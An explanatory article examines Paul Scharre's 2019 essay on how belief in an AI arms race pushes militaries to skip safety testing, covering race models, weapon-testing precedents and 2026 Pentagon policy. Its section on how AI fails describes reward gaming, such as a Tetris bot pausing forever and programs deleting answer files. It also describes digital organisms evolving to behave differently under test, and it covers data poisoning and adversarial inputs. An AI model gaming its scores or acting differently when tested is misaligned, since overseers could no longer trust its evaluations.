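# Paul Scharre's "Killer Apps" and the argument that an AI arms race makes countries cut corners on safety

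## What did Scharre argue in 2019?

*Killer Apps*, subtitled "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", is an essay on military artificial intelligence by the American defense analyst Paul Scharre. Foreign Affairs, a US journal of international politics, published it online on April 16, 2019 and in print in the May/June issue. Scharre argues that if everyone believes an AI race is on, they will rush unsafe systems into service, and that this is a greater danger to a country than falling behind in AI. He calls this a race to the bottom on safety, in which competitors lower their safety standards to keep up with one another and all end up worse off.

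Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion. He told TIME that his interest in robots began in Iraq in 2007, when he expected a technician in a bomb suit and saw a little robot roll up instead. He later worked at the Pentagon and led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. In 2019 he ran the technology program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He is now its executive vice president, according to its biography of him.

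### The setting

Scharre starts from a remark by Vladimir Putin, who said in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world." Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reported that Putin was giving a "science lesson" for the start of the Russian school year and also spoke of unpredictable threats as well as opportunities. By 2019, Scharre writes, Putin's view of AI leadership was commonplace in the world's capitals. China had issued a national plan in July 2017, and China Justice Observer (2017) lists its three goals: keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world by 2030. In early 2019 the White House released its American AI Initiative and the Pentagon released an AI strategy.

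American officials also worried about their own technology companies. Defense One (2018) reported that Google employees urged the company's leaders in April 2018 to stop work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze video footage. Google later dropped the project. Scharre points out that China's government permits no such open dissent, and that its policy of "military-civil fusion" should make it easier to turn commercial advances into military ones.

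Scharre grants that the leading country will gain economic and military advantages, that China could realistically lead by 2030, and that spending more is the logical response to a fear of losing. But he argues that AI is also dangerous to the country that wins.

### The argument in steps

Taken apart, the reasoning runs like this:

1. AI systems are powerful but unreliable. They can outdo people at a task and then fail badly when circumstances change or an enemy interferes.
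2. Testing them often takes more time and money than testing traditional military hardware, and no testing method catches everything.
3. The first country to field certain systems may gain a large advantage over the rest.
4. A government that believes a rival is rushing will therefore feel pressure to shorten its own testing, even if the rival is nowhere near a breakthrough.
5. An AI weapon or cyber tool that fails in service can bring disaster on everyone involved, including the country that fielded it.

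The claim about belief is what sets the essay apart from an ordinary warning about buggy weapons. Two governments could talk themselves into danger with no real race between them. (Whether "arms race" is even the right name is a separate matter. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), a later article by Scharre, rejects the label and keeps the worry about testing.)

### How AI systems fail

Most of the essay's evidence concerns the unreliability of AI systems, and some background on machine learning makes it easier to follow. Older AI systems, such as airplane autopilots and tax software, apply rules that people wrote in advance. In machine learning, the programmer supplies data and the system learns the rules from it. A system trained on thousands of labeled photographs, for example, learns to associate patterns in the images with the names of objects. The usual tool is a neural network,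 a web of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training strengthens the connections that lead to right answers and weakens those that lead to wrong ones. Researchers call a network with many layers "deep", and deep networks set off the AI boom that began in 2012. The rules such a network learns aren't written down anywhere, so people can't check them for mistakes by reading them.

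One result is brittleness, meaning that a system can do well under the conditions of its training but fail badly just outside them, going "from supersmart to superdumb in an instant," as Scharre puts it. He cites cars whose autopilots worked well in some conditions but drove into trucks, concrete barriers and parked cars in others. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a July workshop paper, Scharre (2019) adds that the first version of AlphaGo, a program that played the board game go at a superhuman level, reportedly could not play well if someone changed the size of the board.

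A system can also score well without doing what its developers want, because they have to express their goal as a score and the easiest way to raise it may be a loophole. Scharre's examples include a bot that learned to pause Tetris before the last brick fell so it would never lose. He presents it alongside two cases from Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by copying, varying and selecting them. In one, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground during a ten-second life, hoping they would evolve legs or a way to slither. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. In the other, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the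 scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and all the other programs.

The Tetris bot comes from an older hobby project, not from that collection as a reader of the essay would think. The program stacked the bricks worse than chance, then paused the game when the next piece would have made it lose. The misattribution is harmless. It matters slightly more that the anecdotes concern digital evolution, while Scharre writes mainly about deep networks. But Lehman and colleagues themselves connect the anecdotes to AI safety, and the problem is in the scoring, which both methods use.

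Training data can cause a different sort of failure, because a system may not work in conditions that its training examples don't represent. Scharre cites a 2018 MIT Media Lab study in which three leading facial recognition systems did much worse on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones. When a deep network does fail, its builders often can't tell why. Scharre cites Ali Rahimi, an AI researcher at Google, who compared machine-learning engineers to the medieval alchemists who discovered glassmaking techniques without understanding the chemistry.

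An enemy can exploit each of these failings. One way is to poison the data that a system learns from. In 2016, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, began repeating racist and anti-Semitic language within 24 hours because users had fed it such language. That poisoning was obvious, but an attacker can also hide bad data so that no human notices it. Another way is to leave the training alone and use an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that the system misreads it. Researchers made a plastic turtle, with subtle swirls in its shell, that an object identification system identified as a rifle. Others stuck a few small black and white squares on a stop sign, and a neural network read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. Scharre's military example is a satellite photograph of a hospital that looks normal to a person but like an airfield to the machine. Attackers can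 build such inputs without seeing the training data or the algorithm. Scharre notes that no known method fully protects against them, whereas programmers can often patch an ordinary security hole once they find it.

The narrowness that Scharre described in AI systems has largely gone by 2026. A single leading model now writes software, proves theorems and reads photographs, which no system could do in 2019. But models still exploit loopholes in the scores that developers set for them, poisoned data and crafted inputs still mislead them, and researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a large network. Broader training data have made failures in unfamiliar settings rarer, but they still happen.

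### Why testing doesn't settle it

In the July paper, Scharre explains why it is harder for an army than for a carmaker to test a system until the faults are out. Waymo, the self-driving car company, had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day, so it could check its simulations against real driving. A military has almost no data from the war it is preparing for. It can test a system on ranges and in simulators, but it learns how the system performs in combat only once combat starts, when the enemy will be trying to break it. The AI systems of 2019 mostly could not improvise, as human soldiers do, when a war turned out different from the exercise.

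The anecdote collection includes a more serious example of the problem, which Scharre doesn't use. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he had the computer test each mutant in isolation and remove any that replicated faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then replication rates began to climb again. The organisms had evolved to respond to the particular inputs of the test environment by not replicating at all, so they passed the test and still copied quickly outside it. This required no intent to deceive, because selection favored whatever passed the test. Once a system has in effect learned to recognize a test, the test gives little information about how the system behaves elsewhere.

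### The hacking tool

Scharre connects the steps with a hypothetical in which a government builds an AI system that can break into enemy networks undetected. The first country to field such a tool would gain "a huge advantage over its competitors." The government might cut testing short and deploy early because it worries that an adversary is building one too.

An example with made-up numbers shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose six more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious malfunction from 10 percent to 2 percent. If officials are sure that no rival has a similar tool, they lose almost nothing by waiting, so they wait. Now suppose they see an even chance that the rival will deploy within those six months. Waiting would reduce the risk of an accident by eight percentage points, but it would also mean an even chance of losing the huge advantage, and plenty of officials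 would deploy. Their decision changes because their estimate of the rival has changed, even though the tool is the same and the rival may have nothing at all.

The rival's officials can make the same calculation, and any sign of haste on one side will raise the other's estimate. Because the tool is meant to stay hidden, neither side can observe much, and both must rely on budgets, rumors and speeches. Scharre therefore thinks careless talk of an arms race could become self-fulfilling.

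The example favors Scharre's argument, though, because the first undetected way into an enemy's networks would obviously be valuable. A six-month lead in software for scheduling repairs would be much less valuable, so there would be less pressure to skip tests. Scharre asserts that going first is an advantage but doesn't try to measure how large it is.

He also doesn't describe in the essay how the hacking tool would go wrong, but the July paper gives an example from finance. In 2012 a runaway algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, more than the company's total assets. Regulators deal with sudden crashes through circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, but no one has that power in war. Scharre considers the danger greatest in cyberspace, where a malfunction could have global effects in seconds.

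The same paper also gives the best reason to doubt the hypothetical, which is that militaries have their own interest in systems that work. A weapon that may fail, or that the enemy can hack, is of little use to them. The argument holds only if fear of the rival outweighs that interest. This is more plausible when much of the damage would be to other people, or when officials underrate the risk.

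The essay's only evidence that the pressure exists is a one-sentence claim that the dynamic "has already played out in other industries, such as self-driving cars." Three months later, Scharre wrote more carefully that a rush to market was a possible contributing factor in accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots.

### Two precedents

The military cases in the essay involve ordinary software. In February 2007, F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. TIME reported that their satellite navigation and communications began to fail when they crossed the International Date Line, because none of their 1.7 million lines of code handled the crossing. Several pilots tried rebooting without success, according to the Honolulu Advertiser, and the jets followed their refueling tankers back to Hawaii. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had a patch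 within 48 hours for the fault, which testing had missed. Scharre says the planes were "nearly stranded" over the Pacific, but the Air Force's own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), mentions only a software issue that affected navigation.

The other precedent is an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) drew on the Pentagon's security tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

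Scharre writes that program managers didn't know about the problems and dismissed GAO's findings as unrealistic, which isn't quite accurate. The results that officials discounted came from the Pentagon's testers, and some program offices already knew about the vulnerabilities. One had fixed only 1 of the 20 identified in an earlier assessment. These facts reflect worse on the Pentagon than Scharre's account does, and they strengthen his point about testing because they show that flaws can go unrepaired even after they are found.

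However, neither case shows that competition caused the flaws. GAO attributed the weaknesses to the growing computerization of weapons, a late start in taking cybersecurity seriously, and a poor grasp of how to build secure systems. The office with 19 unfixed vulnerabilities blamed contractor error. Nobody in the accounts of the F-22 flight says that fear of a rival cut its testing short. The precedents support the claim that militaries field flawed software even after testing it, but they don't show whether belief in a race makes militaries do it more.

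### What else the essay covers

A good part of *Killer Apps* covers dangers other than an arms race. Scharre warns of fake videos, voice cloning and automated phishing, and he discusses surveillance at length: China's use of data analytics and facial recognition against the Uighurs in Xinjiang, and its sale of similar technology abroad. In Zimbabwe, the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to build a national database of faces, and the government agreed to let it send data on millions of faces to China, which would help the company improve its systems on darker skin. Better testing would not prevent these harms, because they come from AI that works. The paper's four closing proposals mostly address AI failures: money for safety research, tougher testing, calmer rhetoric, and cooperation even with hostile countries.

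Scharre writes that there is "no need to fear a robot uprising" because the real threat will come from humans. He thus sets aside misalignment as a large-scale danger of its own. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended, and the Tetris bot and the deleted answer files are small examples of it.

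## Does competition make militaries field unsafe systems?

### The dispute over "arms race"

Several analysts denied in 2019 that countries were in an AI arms race. Heather Roff argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thirteen days after *Killer Apps* went online, that the phrase "misrepresents the competition going on among countries." Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, asked what countries were supposed to be racing toward. Machine learning is a set of methods for recognizing objects, composing symphonies and much else, and it is hard to say what winning at all of that would mean. They also thought the phrase was harmful, because a country that believes it is in an arms race is less willing to share data and software for problems such as climate change and pandemics.

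Scharre came to agree that "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. His paper *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more countries at once, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that amount would raise total spending by less than 1 percent, far below Wallace's threshold. In a later podcast interview, summarized by Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition" instead of an arms race.

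Total military budgets have jumped since then. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that US defense appropriations are about $1 trillion in 2026 and that the White House has requested $1.5 trillion for 2027. If Congress granted the request, American spending would grow far faster than the 10 percent in Wallace's test. But the test also requires a rival's spending to surge at the same time, and AI would still account for only part of the money.

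Scharre still accepts the claim about safety and bases it on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own security make others less secure and lead them to respond. The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't always a mistake, because it may deter an attack. Doing so is harmful when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Gas increased suffering on both sides without giving either a great military advantage.

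He sees two ways this could happen again with AI. Each side may automate more of its operations to keep up with the other's speed, until commanders can no longer follow the fighting. Or each may rush its systems through testing, which is the race to the bottom on safety. Skipping a test saves money, so this kind of race can happen without showing up in military budgets, and Wallace's definition is not an argument against it.

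### How a false belief can start a race

A small game shows how the dilemma works. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Two states are building the same kind of AI weapon, and each can test it fully or rush it into service. If both test, each gains 5. If only one rushes, it gains 7 and the other gains nothing. If both rush, neither gets ahead and each gains 5. But every rushed system carries a 20 percent chance of an accident that costs both states 15, which is an expected loss of 3 to each. With those losses subtracted, a state can expect:

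| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests** | 5 | −3 |
| **State rushes** | 4 | −1 |

A state does best by matching its rival, so its choice between testing and rushing depends on what it expects the rival to do. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival rushing. The expected value of testing is 5(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 5 − 8*p*, and the expected value of rushing is 4(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 4 − 5*p*. Rushing is therefore better when *p* is above one third.

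Now suppose both states are testing, but one hears an alarming speech and estimates a 40 percent chance that its rival is rushing. Testing then looks worth 1.8 and rushing looks worth 2, so it rushes. The rival finds out and rushes too, because it would get −3 by testing and gets −1 by rushing. Both have gone from 5 to −1 because of a mistake, and neither can get back to 5 unless the other also returns to testing.

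How much beliefs matter depends on how bad the accident would be. If the damage would be less than 10, the expected loss is smaller than the extra 2 that a state gains by rushing alone, so each state does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Both states then rush, though both would have been better off testing. If the damage would be more than 25, the expected loss is larger than the 5 that a state gains by matching a rival's rush, so a state never does better by rushing. A false alarm can start a race that wouldn't have happened anyway only if the damage would be between 10 and 25. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast in AI development in general is not clearly good for the people doing it, even selfishly, which is closer to the case where damage is high.

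### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general game, in which several teams race to make the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at enmity 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

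In this model more enmity raises the risk, and so, usually, do more teams. The authors were surprised by the effect of information. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

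In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. It is not always zero, though, and with five teams the 0 percent in the first column becomes 60 percent. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones cut corners, so a team that cuts corners wins only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. Which of these last two cases is worse depends on µ and on enmity, as the table shows.

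Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states building a dangerous military technology. Their main change was to add luck. A better score improves a state's odds of winning, and the race's "decisiveness" determines by how much. At a decisiveness of 6, for example, a state with a lead of 0.1 has about a 65 percent chance of winning. At infinite decisiveness, any lead guarantees a win, as in the older model.

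They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead matters more and luck matters less. Revealing capabilities can raise or lower the danger, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below.

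*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which rivals learn over time and decide when to deploy. A state that is behind cuts corners if it is very hostile and not far behind. It holds off if it is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance. Making a technology safer can do less good than expected, or even do harm, because states respond by taking more risks with it.

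These models only partly match Scharre's argument. They assume that safety precautions slow development and that winning is very valuable, which fits his imagined hacking tool but not most military software. They also assume that everyone knows the true odds, so players may not know a rival's strength but are never systematically wrong about it, whereas Scharre worries about governments that are.

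Emery-Xu and colleagues describe one historical mistake of that sort. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their error, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, Haydn Belfield and a co-author likewise warn that such fears have been overblown, especially in the history of nuclear weapons. The missile case is good evidence that a false belief can drive a buildup, but missile counts don't show whether the fear led anyone to skip safety tests.

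The atomic bomb looks like a closer match. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but they were still worried when they went ahead with the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the haste partly to uncertainty about Germany's bomb program. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, however, so fear of a German bomb can explain the program's pace but hardly the final decision to test.

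### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people race in pairs in a game and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. Players were just as unsafe when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make them more careful. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

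All else equal, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round. Players who were behind also seemed more inclined to take risks, but the evidence for this, and so for the paper's title, is weak. The result was only just statistically significant in one full analysis and not significant in another.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without one. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas the accidents Scharre describes hurt everyone. The results suggest that unsafe choices spread from one competitor to another, which is the second half of his argument, but they don't show whether competition produces the first unsafe choice.

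### Tests that the Pentagon skipped

Scharre's most detailed real-world example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. One known hazard was vortex ring state, in which a rotorcraft that descends too fast sinks into its own downwash and loses lift.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter to the defense secretary, explains what happened to the tests. The program had planned to test the aircraft's flying qualities under 103 conditions, including tests to investigate vortex ring state. Managers cut the list to 49, and crews flew only 33. The 16 conditions they left out involved heavy loads at speeds of 80 knots or less. In April 2000 vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 service members. (Scharre describes all 103 as tests of the hazard, which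 goes slightly further than GAO does.)

GAO blames cost and schedule. Flight testing began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind. Scharre himself quotes the program's manager as saying that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests. GAO had found that managers in many other weapon programs also put off difficult tests, because a failed test makes a program look bad and invites budget cuts. Managers can have these incentives without a foreign rival, and by 1997 the Soviet Union had been gone for years.

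The F-35 fighter is a similar case. It went into production before its first test flight, a decision that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, later called "acquisition malpractice." Scharre doesn't attribute that decision to pressure from a rival either.

Rivalry could still contribute, because officials who fear a competitor may set an early deadline, and a manager who drops tests to meet it will naturally blame the schedule. But the two aircraft show that ordinary budget pressure is enough to make a military skip tests. Measuring how much racing adds would require comparing programs that faced a feared rival with similar programs that didn't, and neither Scharre nor GAO does this.

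Two wartime cases are clearer, because the pressure to hurry plainly came from an enemy. In the Second World War the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and according to Steckler it lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. In Vietnam, hasty fielding left marines with M-16 rifles that were highly prone to failure. But the pressure in these wars was much stronger than a suspicion about what a rival's laboratories might be doing, so these cases are better evidence about war than about peacetime competition.

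### Are militaries too slow to race?

Another objection is that armed forces adopt new technology too slowly for a reckless rush to be their main problem. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists eight barriers to military AI: technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator program to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, one American warship captain put off an AI software update because nobody could be sure how it would behave in combat.

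Scharre had answered this in 2021, arguing that a military can move slowly through most stages of adoption and still skip an important one. The Pentagon started building the F-35 too early, even though the plane took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment.

Steckler's own evidence supports that reply. Most of the drones that Replicator delivered were Switchblades, a model that had done poorly in Ukraine because its early tests hadn't prepared it for heavy electronic jamming. So the program was both late and under-tested. Steckler also warns that bigger budgets could push the Pentagon into a "rush to failure," and reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for more speed. Slow adoption does offer some protection, since a navy that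 installs little AI will have few AI accidents, but that protection is unintended and shrinks as adoption speeds up.

Ukraine is the best example of competition cutting tests short. Approving an unmanned system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This policy is sensible for cheap drones with human pilots, because a failure does little harm and mostly affects the side that bought the drone. In the game above, the harm from an accident would be close to zero, so two states that both rushed would lose very little. Steckler thinks the same policy would be unwise for fully autonomous weapons, where a failure could do far more harm.

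### Drone boats and the Minab school

Recent accidents with military AI are easier to find than evidence of what caused them. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a test the US Navy held off California in July to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another rammed it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. In a separate test some weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat went overboard. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarizes the Reuters report, lists communication failures and human error among the problems.

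These accidents show that the technology was immature. They are weak evidence of a race to the bottom, because the boats failed in trials, where a careful military would want them to fail. They would be stronger evidence if the Navy had sent the boats on operations without fixing the faults.

The strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, was far more serious. American missiles hit the school on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, while Steckler gives more than 175. US forces were using Palantir's Maven system to help choose targets. Steckler reports a US intelligence official's account that such software raised the number of targets a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with image recognition, and to 5,000 once Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude.

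AI's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes that investigation, but its headline mentions no cause other than AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by then.

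If Bloomberg's account is right, better software testing alone might not have prevented the strike on the school, because a system that works as designed will still lead to mistakes when people give it old pictures and don't check the result. The reported causes don't include fear that a rival would field a better system first. Iran was an enemy in a war, not a competitor in AI, and the staff had to keep up with the pace of the bombing. That pressure is closer to Scharre's worry about the speed of automated warfare than to his worry about skipped tests. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures, and The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the command is also using more AI to check the intelligence.

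## What became of the essay's four proposals?

Scharre's Foreign Affairs essay ended with four proposals to the US government. By December 2026, the government had funded some safety research and opened talks with China. Its testing policy had moved toward what he proposed and then well away from it, and its rhetoric was more warlike than in 2019.

### Money for safety research

Scharre wanted the White House to put more of its American AI Initiative into safety research and to ask Congress for extra money. Companies were spending billions on commercial uses of AI, and he thought the government could usefully pay for basic research. He wanted the government to build on AI Next, a $2 billion, five-year program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that aimed to fix many of the weaknesses of narrow AI.

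He doesn't spell out how research would reduce the pressure to rush, but one way is by making tests quicker. In the earlier example of the hacking tool, six months of testing came with an even chance that the rival would deploy first. Suppose better methods gave the same assurance in one month. If the rival's chance of deploying is the same every month, the risk of losing the lead while testing falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent, and many more officials would wait. (As *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns, states may cancel some of this benefit by taking more risks.)

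Federal spending on AI research has grown. Agencies outside the Pentagon requested a little under $1 billion for it in fiscal year 2020, and Stanford University's AI Index put the figure for 2023 at about $1.8 billion. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a panel that Congress set up under Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended doubling this spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

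These totals cover all AI research and don't list safety separately. The programs plainly about safety are small. In 2023 the National Science Foundation launched a $20 million grant program for safe learning systems, with part of the money from Open Philanthropy, a private funder. Congress allowed the new US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024. Together that is less than 2 percent of the 2023 total. DARPA did more, including a program to defend AI systems against adversarial examples, but how much of the $2 billion counts as safety research depends on the definition.

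The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan that July backed research on making AI understandable, controllable and robust, but didn't name a sum. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts for military AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call these the right priorities but point out that Congress has yet to fund them. AI companies now pay for much of the safety research that Scharre wanted the government to fund, though they mostly study their own models rather than weapons.

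### Tougher tests and red teams

Scharre argued that testers should check whether a system keeps working while an adversary tries to defeat it, as well as whether it meets its design specifications. He wanted them to use simulations, as makers of self-driving cars do. He also wanted the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to set up red teams to attack AI systems before they went into service. Making a test mandatory prevents officials who are tempted to skip it from doing so. If a rival can see that the rule is enforced, it also has less reason to hurry.

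For several years the Pentagon moved in this direction. The National Security Commission on AI recommended dedicated red teams, which agencies might have to share because so few people had the skills. In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed a memorandum on responsible AI that called for a testing framework with real-time monitoring and user feedback. In one later trial, more than 200 participants probed language models meant for military medicine and reported over 800 possible flaws. In 2025 DARPA began a program to build a red team for battlefield AI.

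The Pentagon's AI office also published testing guidelines, but it had little to test models with. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Pentagon lacks a working collection of military benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. Only about 2 percent of the benchmark studies the analysts found concerned defense, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. A model can therefore do very well on public tests while nobody knows how it would handle a commander's vague order or an enemy's deception.

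In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Kane and Chaudhry report that he cut its staff roughly in half and allowed seven days for the change, while Steckler puts the cut at nearly 74 percent. Both figures can be right, because Hegseth's order left 46 of the office's 94 government staff, a cut of 51 percent, and also ended its contractor support, which the larger figure seems to include. He cited duplicated work and savings of about $300 million a year, not a foreign rival. Kane and Chaudhry add that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list.

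### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department. The memorandum adopts almost exactly the reasoning Scharre had warned against (Department of War, 2026). "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future," Hegseth writes, and therefore "speed wins." He tells officials to treat "the risks of imperfect alignment" as smaller than the risks of moving too slowly.

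He doesn't define alignment. He probably means the opposite of misalignment, though a Pentagon official could conceivably mean agreement among offices. He also doesn't estimate either of the risks he compares. The comparison may well be right for some systems and wrong for others, because it depends on how much harm a failure would do. One of the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects" gives chatbots to three million staff. Another develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The same rule about risk covers both projects, even though a mistake in the second could kill people.

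The memorandum also requires that the department be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Hegseth argues that models improve quickly and the military shouldn't use ones that are months or years old. This has some merit even on safety grounds, since newer models often make fewer mistakes. But a new model can also fail in new ways, and 30 days is a short time to find them.

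His instruction on testing is ambiguous. He tells officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing, security approvals, and "test and evaluation and certification." Read strictly, this could mean removing whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," and the word "other" implies that testing is one of those policies. He repeated the list in a speech at SpaceX that month. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks" and was "blowing up" those barriers. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, similarly expects every leader "to dismantle barriers" in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

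A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. It can't waive the realistic operational tests that Congress requires before a major weapon goes into full production, but much AI software isn't part of a major weapon program. Scharre helped write Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons. The board could waive that requirement because the directive is department policy rather than law.

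The department's choice of metrics may matter as much as the requirements it waives. Hegseth asks for monthly figures on how fast the pace-setting projects deploy their systems, and for measures of how much people use AI and what it does for their missions. He also wants benchmarks for "model objectivity," by which he means freedom from ideological tuning. He does not ask for failure rates. The V-22's managers dropped tests to meet a funding deadline, and managers who must report deployment speed every month have a similar reason to drop slow tests.

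Parts of the strategy could improve testing. One project speeds up simulation, and another has elite units try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Hegseth also wants operators' feedback "within days not years." In effect, much of the testing would happen during use. As in Ukraine, that is reasonable for cheap equipment whose failures do little harm.

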